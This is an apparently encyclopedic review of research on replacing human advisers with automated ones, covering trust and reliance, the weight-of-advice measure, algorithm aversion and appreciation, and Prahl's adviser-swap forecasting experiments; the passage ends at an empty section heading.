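# Replacing human advisers with automated ones: handover, trust calibration and over-reliance

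## What it means to replace a human adviser with a machine

An adviser recommends a choice or an estimate to a decision-maker, who makes the final decision. Doctors advise patients, bankers advise savers and colleagues advise managers, and organisations now give some of these jobs to software. An automated adviser may be a statistical forecast, an investment app or a chatbot, and it also leaves the decision to a person. Replacement means that an automated adviser takes over a role that a human held. Researchers in psychology, communication, forecasting and computer science study how people respond to automated advice and whether following it improves their decisions.

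A manager who orders supplies for a hospital's operating rooms might have to decide how to split next month's latex gloves, by percentage, between smaller and larger sizes. She studies a graph of past use, settles on a figure, and then hears the figure suggested by a surgeon who has managed operating rooms for ten years. After ten forecasts, the surgeon is no longer available, and a program called OptiLytics supplies the figure instead. *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) put online participants in roughly this position and swapped the adviser halfway through. *Out with the humans, in with the machines* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) also used this design. The surgeon and the program each give a single number, so almost nothing changes except the source of the advice.

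In 2016 the Royal Bank of Scotland said that it was scaling back face-to-face investment advice and putting money into an online platform for customers with less than £250,000 to invest. Richer clients could still talk to a person, according to Fox Business' *RBS To Cut Jobs As It Moves To Robo Advisers* (2016), which put the loss at 550 investment-advising jobs. Computer Weekly's *Automated financial advice service causes RBS job losses* gave a figure of 220 face-to-face adviser roles. In Which?'s *Is your bank leaving you behind*, a survey of the British consumer group's members, 14% said their bank had removed face-to-face appointments in the previous two years. UBS, by contrast, closed its automated adviser more than seven years after launching it, Fintech News Switzerland reported.

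### Adding a machine, replacing the adviser, letting the machine decide

Suppose the hospital buys the forecasting program and keeps the surgeon. The manager can now check one figure against the other, so the hospital has added a machine beside the adviser. If the surgeon leaves and the program stays, the hospital has replaced him. If the program places the glove order itself, the manager no longer takes advice and can at most step in when something looks wrong. Engineers grade such arrangements by "level of automation". Prahl illustrates the scale with a sales forecast. One system offers an estimate for a person to consider, a more automated one decides but lets a person override it, and a fully autonomous one acts without anybody.

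A single product can both advise and decide. HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, uses a staffing platform called Timpani at nearly 80 hospitals to help nurse leaders forecast how many staff they need, according to the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The 'immediate value' of AI at HCA*, HCA's Mangesh Patil says the platform generates schedules and then gives "decision support" once they are in place. This is advice to a nurse leader, but it may look like a decision to a nurse on the schedule. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which examines Timpani among other tools, opens with a fictional nurse who spends a week failing to find anyone able to override her hospital's scheduling system. She is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story can't show how common the problem is,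 but it suggests that a machine is still advising only if somebody has both the authority and the means to overrule it.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses "trust" to mean a state of mind, a willingness to accept the risk that the advice is bad. Prahl follows an influential account that traces trust to three judgements about the adviser: ability, benevolence (whether the adviser means well by the person advised) and integrity (whether the adviser holds principles that person accepts). Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice, regardless of how one feels about it.

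Trust and reliance don't always go together. The manager's order is due at five. She thinks the program handled last winter badly and doesn't believe this month's figure either, but she has no time to redo the work and nobody to ask, so she types the figure in. She relies on the program without trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the things that lead people to rely on AI. Conversely, a customer may trust the bank's app but ignore its recommendation to buy shares because he has just found a house and needs the cash.

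Replacement tends to widen the gap between using advice and trusting it, because it often removes the alternative. Prahl argues that using advice is evidence of trust only where the decision-maker has a real choice and something to lose. Customers below the Royal Bank of Scotland's threshold could no longer choose a face-to-face adviser at that bank, so their use of the platform would be weak evidence that they trusted it. When a bank cites heavy use of its app as proof of trust, that use probably reflects the lack of an alternative.

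Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work well for yes-or-no questions, but a forecast is nearly always slightly wrong, and following it may still be the best choice. Over-reliance should therefore mean following wrong advice when one's own judgement, or another available source, would have been more accurate. Suppose the program forecast that small sizes would make up 56% of glove use, the manager guessed 70%, and the actual figure was 50%. She did well to follow the program, but less well if the surgeon was still available and would have said 51%. An awkward consequence of this definition is that a hospital can appear to reduce over-reliance by dismissing the surgeon, because he is then no longer an available source.

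Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the manager rejects a forecast that would have improved her order. Both terms describe actions rather than feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about over-reliance, which they say is usually unintended.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of the laboratory evidence on advice comes from a procedure dating back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A participant, called the "judge", makes an estimate, receives advice, and then either revises the estimate or keeps it. Researchers now use the same procedure with AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and made their prediction and confidence rating again. Of the 22 studies of AI advice that Raees and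 Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step protocol.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved the judge:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the manager first estimates 40, the adviser says 60, and she revises to 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5, because she moved halfway to the adviser's estimate. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted 60. People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the common range for the average weight.

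The measure also helps to distinguish adding an adviser from replacing one. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated similar weights for forecasts that people made with a company's AI, a personal AI, or both. The company's AI alone received a weight of 0.65, which implies about 0.35 for the person's own first forecast. When people used both, the company's AI received 0.37, the personal AI 0.28, and the first forecast still 0.35. Adding the personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight on the company's AI and hardly changed the weight on the person's own forecast. The estimates are imprecise (the interval around 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79) and both advisers were machines, but a hospital that adds a program alongside its surgeon should at least expect the surgeon's influence to shrink.

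Most importantly, the weight of advice does not take into account whether the advice was right. The manager who moved from 40 to 50 after hearing 60 scores 0.5 in every row below.

| Right answer | Error of first estimate (40) | Error of advice (60) | Error of revised estimate (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| 38 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the right answer is 62, she under-relied, because she should have moved nearly all the way to the adviser's estimate. If it is 38, she over-relied, because she should have kept her first estimate, yet her final error is the same 12 points. If it is 50, moving halfway was exactly right. A high average weight on advice therefore doesn't show that people rely on it correctly, and researchers who want to know whether they do need measures that also account for the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal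 and moral questions may have no single right answer.

The average weight people give to advice can also fail to describe any individual. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice among declining the advice, adopting it whole and compromising. If half of a bank's customers ignore the app's advice and half follow it completely, the mean weight is 0.5. A designer who takes that mean as evidence that customers compromise will design the app for behaviour that none of them show.

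The formula for the weight of advice also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. The case is then dropped, even though hearing an expert agree may have made the judge more confident. When the two are merely close, small revisions can produce very large weights. For example, a first estimate of 40, advice of 41 and a revision to 43 give a weight of 3. Prahl limited all values to the range from 0 to 1, reasoning that moving away from the advice is no more than ignoring it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did the same and also dropped cases in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart. Under those rules, the weight of advice was 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The weight fitted to the pooled forecasts for the same personal AI, shown alone, was 0.55. This gap of 0.14 between two ways of measuring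 one adviser is a reason for caution about small differences between a human and a machine, at least when they come from different experiments.

### What a human adviser does besides recommend

The surgeon in Prahl's experiment only has to produce a number. Outside the laboratory, human advisers do more. They ask questions, sometimes about facts the client had not thought relevant. A good adviser knows the client and remembers, for example, that he sold everything in the last crash and regretted it. Advisers also reassure clients and answer for their mistakes, in that the client knows whom to complain to and an employer or a court knows whom to hold responsible.

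The investment company Vanguard ran a service that split these jobs between software and people. An algorithm managed the portfolio, while a human adviser explained what the algorithm was doing, gave continuing support and helped with matters such as tax and estate planning. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) used the service's records from 2014 to 2018 to estimate what the advisers contributed. Vanguard assigned clients to advisers by workload, so the researchers could treat the assignment as close to random. They compared clients of advisers who tended to keep their clients with clients of advisers who tended to lose them. In calm markets, having a high-retention adviser cut the tendency to quit by about 23%, and the effect was largest in downturns.

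Among experienced clients, who had already seen what the algorithm could do, the reduction was still about 21%. Greig and colleagues take this to mean that many clients find dealing with an algorithm unpleasant, apart from any doubts about its skill, and that a person can ease the discomfort. The result is good evidence that reassurance is a real service, but weaker evidence about replacing advisers, because every client had some human adviser and staying with a service does not show that a client is making good decisions.

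Chatbots cover more of this list than OptiLytics does. As Ibrahim and colleagues observe, language models ask follow-up questions and express helpfulness and empathy. Responsibility for mistakes is harder to transfer, because it depends on organisational and legal arrangements and very little on how well the software talks. Wells and Park describe hospitals that expect nurses to work with untested AI tools but give them no guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. An organisation that replaces an adviser has to reassign each of the adviser's jobs or accept that nobody will do it.

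### Three hard cases

A financial adviser who types his client's question into a chatbot and passes the answer off as his own has not been replaced, because the client still meets, questions and blames the same person. He has added a machine beside himself, and he is now also a decision-maker because he decides what to tell the client. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. In situations like these, the quality of the advice depends on the software, but the client's trust is still based on the professional, and the client has no cue to revise it. If the adviser stops checking the answers, the software makes the recommendations and the human only delivers them and takes the blame.

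If a woman decides on her own to stop calling her lawyer and ask a chatbot instead, software has taken over the adviser's role, so the case fits the definition of replacement. But there is no handover, the organised passage of information, authority and duties from one adviser to the next, because the lawyer keeps both the file and the duties. People may be starting to make a similar switch for financial advice. *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that some people under 45 turn to AI first, and *How banks can stay ahead on financial advice in the AI era* (Ni, 2026) cites survey data in which consumers trust outside AI tools nearly as much as their own bank. Consulting AI first is only replacement if the person never goes on to see an adviser. People who switch by choice have presumably also decided that the chatbot is good enough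 for them, so they are a poor guide to customers whose bank made the switch for them.

When a firm swaps one model for another, no human loses the role, so no human adviser has been replaced. Prahl calls this kind of upgrade modernisation. He borrows his definition of automation from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 described it as a system that performs a function a human did or conceivably could perform, and he reads that definition as excluding upgrades from one technology to another. He used a swap between two programs as a comparison for the swap from surgeon to software. The decision-maker still has a new adviser after such an upgrade. It may fail on different cases from the old one, and what she learned about when to doubt the old model may no longer apply. If the firm keeps the same name and screen, she may not know that she has anything to relearn.

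## What people expect of machine advice and of human advice

Before the hospital manager sees her first forecast from OptiLytics, she has some idea of how accurate a program should be, and it differs from what she expected of the surgeon. These expectations influence how much weight she gives the first forecasts, and perhaps how she reacts when one is badly wrong. Researchers have mostly studied such expectations without replacing one adviser with another. Instead, they gave each participant one adviser or asked participants to choose between two. Nearly all the automated advisers in these experiments were statistical models or programs that supplied only a number or a recommendation. People may well expect different things of a chatbot, because it can explain its answer, apologise for a mistake or sound sure of itself.

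### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is the expectation that machines make no errors while people naturally do. It began as an explanation for two findings that seemed to conflict. According to *Algorithm aversion? On the influence of advice accuracy on trust in algorithmic advice* (2022), people trusted an automated aid more than a human one but were also more likely to stop using it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested in 2002 that this high expectation of machines could produce both results, and Madhavan and Wiegmann took up the idea in their 2007 comparison of trust in people and machines.

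Expectancy violations theory describes how people react when someone behaves in a way they didn't expect. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed it in the 1970s, at first to explain how people react when somebody stands closer to them than they expect. People notice the unexpected behaviour and try to work out what it means and whether it is welcome. An unwelcome surprise does more damage than the same behaviour would have done if they had expected it.

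Suppose the manager expects the program's forecasts to miss by 2 percentage points and the surgeon's by 8, and each then misses by 12. The program's error is 10 points larger than she expected, while the surgeon's is only 4 points larger. If her loss of trust grows with the surprise, she loses more trust in the program than in the surgeon for the same mistake.

This doesn't yet explain why she would end up preferring the surgeon. She trusted the program more at first, so a larger loss of trust might only leave her trusting the two equally. The schema also needs an assumption about what errors mean. She may think that the surgeon slipped and will learn from it, whereas a program that gets one forecast wrong has a fault and will go wrong again. Someone could hold this assumption without expecting programs to be free of errors, and so treat even an expected error as a sign of a fault.

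*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) uses the closely related expectation-confirmation theory, which breaks the process into measurable steps. People form beliefs and attitudes about an algorithm before they use it. Afterwards they compare its performance with those beliefs, feel satisfied or disappointed, revise their view, and use the algorithm more or less than before.

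There is good evidence that an algorithm's failures affect trust more than its successes. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose between two pictures, saw an algorithm's suggestion, chose again, learned whether the final choice was right, and rated their trust in the algorithm. A wrong suggestion lowered trust more than a correct one raised it. Trust fell further when the final answer was also wrong, and perhaps slightly further when the participant had picked the right picture unaided. The researchers had told everyone that the algorithm was imperfect, so the penalty doesn't depend on expecting perfection. But the experiment didn't include a human adviser, and people's trust in a human might also respond more to failures than to successes.

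### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people treat machines more harshly comes from *Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how their own predictions turned out for 15 students, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

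The model's average error was about 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results. They were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. When the analysis included only people who had seen the model do better, the effect was statistically clear in the larger of the two airline studies, which had 1,036 participants, but not in the smaller one.

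Participants in that larger study also estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right, which is close to a direct measure of the schema.

| Forecaster | Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | Expected by people who had seen both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

People expected more of the model than of themselves, though the 30 out of 50 they expected of it is far from perfect. They also expected far too much of themselves. Among people who had seen both sets of results, estimates for the model and for themselves were each about 48% lower than among people who had seen neither, so on this measure they were no more forgiving of their own errors. Confidence, however, was lower only for the model. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.75 among people who had seen neither set of results and 3.36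 among those who had seen both, while people's confidence in their own forecasts was practically the same in the two groups. Whether people are harder on machines seems to depend partly on how researchers ask.

Even after seeing the model's errors, people expected it to get more states exactly right than they would themselves, so they can't have rejected it only because they believed it was worse. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. Part of the reason may be discomfort with algorithms, which Greig and colleagues inferred among Vanguard's clients. Better information about accuracy might not reduce that discomfort.

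Some evidence also suggests that people expect a machine to repeat its errors. Participants in these studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. The average ratings were between 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. Dietvorst and colleagues call these questions exploratory, and they didn't test whether the belief caused anyone to abandon the model.

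Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, looked for the same effect in how much people use advice. Participants didn't use human advice more than automated advice overall, but after bad advice, their use of the automated adviser fell significantly more than their use of the human one. A conference press release, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), appears to describe the same experiment. Participants made 14 forecasts about scheduling operating rooms, a task new to them, with help from either an "advanced computer system" or a person experienced in managing operating rooms. The adviser gave bad advice on the seventh forecast. According to the release, participants then rapidly abandoned the computer but reacted much less strongly against the human.

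This experiment did not replace one adviser with another, so it shows how people punish an error when they have only ever had one adviser. People who have just lost a human adviser may also judge the program against that person (a contrast effect). Participants said they had much more in common with the human adviser than with the computer, although they had no relationship with either. This might help explain why they forgave the human adviser, since people know from their own experience how a competent person can make a mistake.

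People sometimes favour advice simply because it is labelled as human. In a stock-price experiment, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups the same forecasts, attributing them to a human expert for one group and to a statistical method for the other (*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, 2009). Dietvorst and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people give more weight to human input.

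### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used nearly the same method and got the opposite result. In each of their judge-adviser experiments, everyone received the same advice, which the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to people. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Task | Participants | Advice attributed to people | Advice attributed to an algorithm |
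|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' positions in the music charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The third row is the most surprising, because romance is not an obvious use for a formula. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict that result. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight, but participants gave it about 0.1 less. The preference persisted when people could compare the two sources. In another experiment, 75% of participants chose to hear from an algorithm rather than from another participant.

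People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314. To be as accurate as possible, people should have moved their own estimates about halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 0.24 of the way towards the person's and 0.34 of the way towards the algorithm's, so they underused the algorithm's advice by a much wider margin. "Appreciation" here therefore means only that people gave the algorithm more weight than they gave human advice.

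### Seeing the adviser make a mistake

Logg and colleagues argue that the two sets of findings don't conflict, because their own participants received advice without learning how accurate it had been. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants either preferred the model or had no clear preference until they saw its results. On this reading, people start out willing to use an algorithm and turn against it when they see it err. This explanation also fits Prahl and Van Swol's 2017 result, but it fits several later experiments poorly.

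In *On the influence of advice accuracy*, 389 people at a German university forecast demand for a product with advice from an algorithm or a colleague. The researchers set the advice to be better than participants' own forecasts, about as good, or worse. Participants forecast twice, and after each round they learned how far off they and the adviser had been. Before any feedback, the weight they gave the algorithm's advice did not differ significantly from the weight they gave the colleague's.

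| Average error of the advice | Weight on colleague, before and after feedback | Weight on algorithm, before and after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (better than participants) | 0.30, then 0.39 | 0.38, then 0.42 |
| 10.7% (about equal) | 0.44, then 0.28 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| 15.1% (worse) | 0.42, then 0.28 | 0.45, then 0.28 |

Bad advice put people off both advisers about equally. When the advice was no better than their own forecasts, people turned away from the colleague but stayed with the algorithm, the reverse of what the schema predicts. They had expected the algorithm to be more accurate (an average error of 8.5%, against 10.9% for the colleague), yet they did not penalise it for falling short. The difference between the advisers in the middle row is only just statistically significant, and the experiment stopped after two forecasts. I think this is too weak to support a general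 claim that people forgive machines, but it is some evidence against the schema.

Leffrang and colleagues tested a more dramatic breach of expectations. Their 87 participants managed flood protection for a city and forecast a river's level over ten rounds, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first round's advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens, but later advice was good. Immediately after the bad forecast, the change in participants' use of advice did not differ detectably between the two advisers. From the second round to the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert's. The sample is small, and the evidence for faster recovery with the algorithm is borderline in one of the two analyses. Participants also hadn't expected more of the algorithm than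 of the expert at the outset, so the schema's starting condition was not met.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Prahl and Van Swol's adviser failed on the seventh forecast, after participants had seen it do well, whereas Leffrang and colleagues' adviser failed immediately. A sudden failure by a program that has been reliable for months may surprise people more than a poor start. Neither experiment varied the timing, so this is a guess.

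Darrah, Cheung and colleagues pose a more direct challenge in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference presentation. They wanted to test whether advice that combined human and algorithmic input could reduce aversion. To produce aversion in the first place, they gave participants in two preregistered studies feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. Participants showed no aversion, and they discounted advice less when they thought an algorithm had at least partly produced it. Seeing an imperfect record is evidently not enough to turn people against an algorithm, at least when they can adjust towards its advice rather than having to accept or reject it outright, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to.

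In other experiments, people trusted a human expert more than an AI, contrary to the schema. They assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers in a simulated chemical plant, with help from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision-support program. For half of them, the adviser made one obvious mistake. Average trust was 85 for the human and 76 for the AI on loans, 83 and 66 on X-rays, and 79 and 67 at the plant. Mistakes generally lowered trust, but no more for the machines than for the human. Participants gave these ratings after working with the adviser, so the ratings may reflect that experience as well as their first expectations. When participants imagined being assessed themselves, they preferred a machine to the human. A bank's staff and its loan applicants might therefore want different advisers for the same decision.

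### Choosing against oneself or against another person

Many studies of aversion ask people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, which mixes distrust of machines with confidence in oneself. Logg and colleagues separated the two by reusing the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own estimates above another participant's, so self-confidence probably explains most of the gap.

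In their final study, Dietvorst and colleagues had 354 people choose between the model and an earlier participant. Those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it, so a preference for one's own judgement doesn't explain the effect of seeing errors. Choosing between a machine and another person is closer to replacing an adviser, but an anonymous participant is a weak stand-in for a surgeon or a banker the client has known for years.

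### The task and the human adviser's expertise

People may also trust algorithms more on tasks that look objective. *On the influence of advice accuracy* summarises a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, who asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a very well qualified person. People said they would trust the algorithm more only on more objective tasks where they were used to algorithms, such as forecasting the weather or stock prices. They seem to trust algorithms less in medicine. Leffrang and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients fear a medical AI will overlook what is unusual about them.

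The objectivity of the task can't fully explain these preferences, because Önkal and colleagues found that people preferred human advice on stock prices, and Logg and colleagues found that they preferred an algorithm's advice on romantic attraction. The human adviser's standing seems to matter at least as much. The human adviser was an expert in Önkal and colleagues' study and in the loan, X-ray and chemical-plant experiments, while Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with ordinary participants. An organisation that replaces a specialist should probably expect more resistance than the results on algorithm appreciation suggest, although expertise didn't help the human adviser in the flood experiment.

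Surveys of initial trust may not reveal that resistance. In *On the influence of advice accuracy*, people who reported more trust in the colleague gave his first advice more weight, but trust in the algorithm predicted how much people used its advice only after they had seen it perform. A bank that asks customers whether they trust an app they have never used may learn very little about whether they will follow its advice.

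### Experienced decision-makers

Professional experience can make people less willing to take advice, whether from people or algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, whose work involved more forecasting. Both groups estimated a person's weight and gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union by mid-2017. They then received advice attributed to an algorithm or to people, and could revise their answers.

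Members of the public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either. Their forecasts of the three events were about as accurate as the public's when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from the algorithm, because the public used the algorithm's advice and the professionals largely didn't. However, the advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came days before the deadline, so forecasters with higher estimates did well to ignore it on that question. The two groups also differed in age, sex and reward, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to experience.

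Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result. In a hospital, the manager who has ordered gloves for twenty years may therefore be the person least likely to use the new program, even in months when its forecast is better than hers.

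## Experiments in which a machine takes over from a human adviser

When Prahl wrote his 2018 dissertation, he knew of no controlled experiment in which a machine replaced a human adviser, so he ran his own. His participants were American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Some made forecasts for a hospital and others for a refugee agency. Prahl and Van Swol's 2021 article compares the two tasks.

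### Twenty forecasts and two advisers

Each participant in the hospital task made 20 forecasts and could revise each one after seeing the adviser's figure. A feedback screen then showed how far off the revised forecast and the advice had been. It also gave the participant's average error so far, in large red type, and an estimate of what the latest error had cost the hospital, at $1,000 per percentage point. The most accurate participant would win a $100 gift card.

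After the tenth forecast, participants rated their adviser and learned they would have a new one for the remaining ten. Prahl gave the human and the program matching credentials. The surgeon, Logan, had worked for the hospital group for ten years, and the program, OptiLytics, used ten years of the group's data. Some participants moved to the other kind of adviser, while the rest moved to a second surgeon, Cameron, or a second program, OperationAid. After Prahl removed incomplete or fraudulent responses and people who failed attention checks, 308 participants remained.

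| Group | First ten forecasts | Last ten forecasts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-to-machine | Surgeon | Program | 73 |
| Machine-to-human | Program | Surgeon | 82 |
| Machine-to-machine | Program | Another program | 77 |
| Human-to-human | Surgeon | Another surgeon | 76 |

The survey software calculated the advice from each participant's own forecast, making it a set percentage better or worse, so everyone received equally good advice at the same point in the experiment. The new adviser's advice was better than the participant's own forecast on eight of the ten forecasts and worse on the sixth and eighth. The first adviser also had an unreliable spell, which matters for interpreting the results.

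### Use of the new adviser before and after an error

Over the last ten forecasts, Prahl found no detectable difference in the average weight of advice between people who had changed from one kind of adviser to the other (0.515) and people who hadn't (0.495). He had expected people to use an adviser less if it was of a different kind from the one they were used to. The effects he did find were confined to a few forecasts.

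In the first three forecasts after the change, participants gave a weight of 0.536 to machines that had replaced humans and 0.443 to humans that had replaced machines (p = 0.035). Most of the gap came from the second forecast, where it was 0.189. It was 0.099 on the first forecast, which is not statistically clear, and had vanished by the third. Participants had only a description of the new adviser when they made the first forecast. Perhaps the description alone did little, and people leaned towards the machine only after seeing it get a forecast right.

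The early gap appeared again when Prahl ran the hospital task with about 330 more people and added a short reason to each piece of advice. The reason was either analytic ("Data analysis suggests") or intuitive ("A gut feeling leads me to suggest"), and either kind could come from the surgeon or the program. The reasons made no detectable difference, even when a program's forecast came with an intuitive one. In the first three forecasts after the change, participants gave the machine's advice a weight of 0.533 and the human's 0.452 (p = 0.005). The early lead for machines is therefore the best-supported finding about use.

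However, this lead compares a machine with a human, so it doesn't show that replacing a human made people use the machine more. Testing that requires comparing a machine that replaced a human with one that replaced another machine. Prahl reports this comparison only for all ten forecasts together, where the weights were 0.553 and 0.487 (p = 0.074). The printed t statistic of 1.404 would give a p value of about 0.16. But the means and standard deviations imply a t of about 1.80, which matches the printed p value, so 1.404 is probably a misprint. Even with a p value of 0.074, the result is only suggestive.

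The reaction to bad advice is clearer. The sixth piece of advice after the change was worse than the participant's own forecast, and the feedback screen showed this clearly. The table shows how far the weight of advice on the seventh forecast fell below its average over the previous six.

| New adviser | Previous adviser | Fall in weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 0.274 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.114 |
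| Human | Machine | 0.076 |
| Human | Human | 0.203 |

People abandoned a machine more sharply if it had replaced a human (p = 0.007). They seemed more forgiving of a human who had replaced a machine than of one who had replaced another human, but this difference is borderline. Prahl reports p = 0.049, but his means and standard deviations imply about 0.06.

The human-to-human group's fall was larger than the machine-to-machine group's, which fits poorly with the perfect automation schema. Prahl didn't test this difference, and it could easily be chance. Still, people in this task showed no sign of being harder on machines in general. They were harder on a machine only if they had just worked with a human.

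The advice on the seventh forecast was good again, so a participant who stopped following the program's advice at that point was under-relying on it. Her forecast was less accurate as a result.

Part of the machine's steep fall came from its high starting point. Prahl reports changes, but his averages also allow a rough estimate of the levels. If $F$ is the average weight over the first six forecasts after the change and $L$ is the average over the last four, then the average over all ten is

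$$\frac{6F + 4L}{10}$$

In the human-to-machine group, the overall average was 0.553 and $L$ was 0.139 below $F$, so $F$ was about 0.61 and $L$ about 0.47. In the machine-to-machine group, the overall average was 0.487 and $L$ was 0.075 below $F$, so $F$ was about 0.52 and $L$ about 0.44. Subtracting the falls in the table gives about 0.33 for the seventh forecast in the human-to-machine group and 0.40 in the machine-to-machine group. So the program that had replaced a surgeon had unusually little influence immediately after its error, but over the last four forecasts it had about as much influence as the program that had replaced a program. Its larger decline from $F$ to $L$ was mostly the loss of its earlier lead. The experiment can't show how quickly use would have recovered, because the second piece of bad advice came on the eighth forecast and only two forecasts followed.

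### A contrast effect, or an earlier disappointment?

Prahl explains these results as a contrast effect, in which people judge something differently because of what they judged just before it. For example, an unattractive face looks worse to people who have just seen an attractive one. Contrast effects are most likely when people have time to compare, when little else changes between the two judgements, and when something bad happens. All three conditions held in the hospital task, where participants had no time limit, only the adviser changed, and the new adviser gave bad advice.

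Suppose the hospital manager has received ten forecasts from a surgeon whom she expects to make the occasional mistake. When the program takes over, its supposed consistency stands out, so she gives its first forecasts more weight and is more shocked by its first bad one. If she moves from the program to the surgeon instead, his ability to notice and correct a mistake stands out, and she forgives him more readily. The falls in the table fit this account well.

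These results also fit a simpler account. People in the machine-to-machine group had already seen one program give bad advice, so they may have expected less of the second program, used it less from the start and had less trust to lose when it failed. If so, the human-to-machine group's response was not unusual. Prahl accepts that his data can't rule this out. He argues, however, that people who already expected a program to fail should have been less upset when it did, and the machine-to-machine group reported more negative emotions with the second program than with the first. But people can get more annoyed when the same thing goes wrong twice, so this isn't strong evidence against the simpler account.

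The first ten forecasts offer another way to compare the two accounts. The baseline is the weight people give a machine when they start with it. Contrast would raise that weight when the machine follows a human, while disappointment would lower it when the machine follows another machine.

| Average weight over ten forecasts | As first adviser | After a human | After a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
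| Machine | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.487 |
| Human | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.490 |

The machine gained about 0.05 by following a human and lost only about 0.01 by following another machine, which tentatively suggests a contrast effect. Prahl doesn't test this comparison, though, and participants had already made ten forecasts when they met their second adviser, so practice may have changed how much advice of any kind they wanted. A better experiment would include people who made ten forecasts alone and then received advice from a program. They would have the same practice but no earlier adviser to compare the program with.

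The table also shows that participants did not initially prefer the machine in this task. If anything, they gave slightly more weight to the human when each was the first adviser (p = 0.051). The early lead for machines appeared only after the change.

### The refugee-aid task

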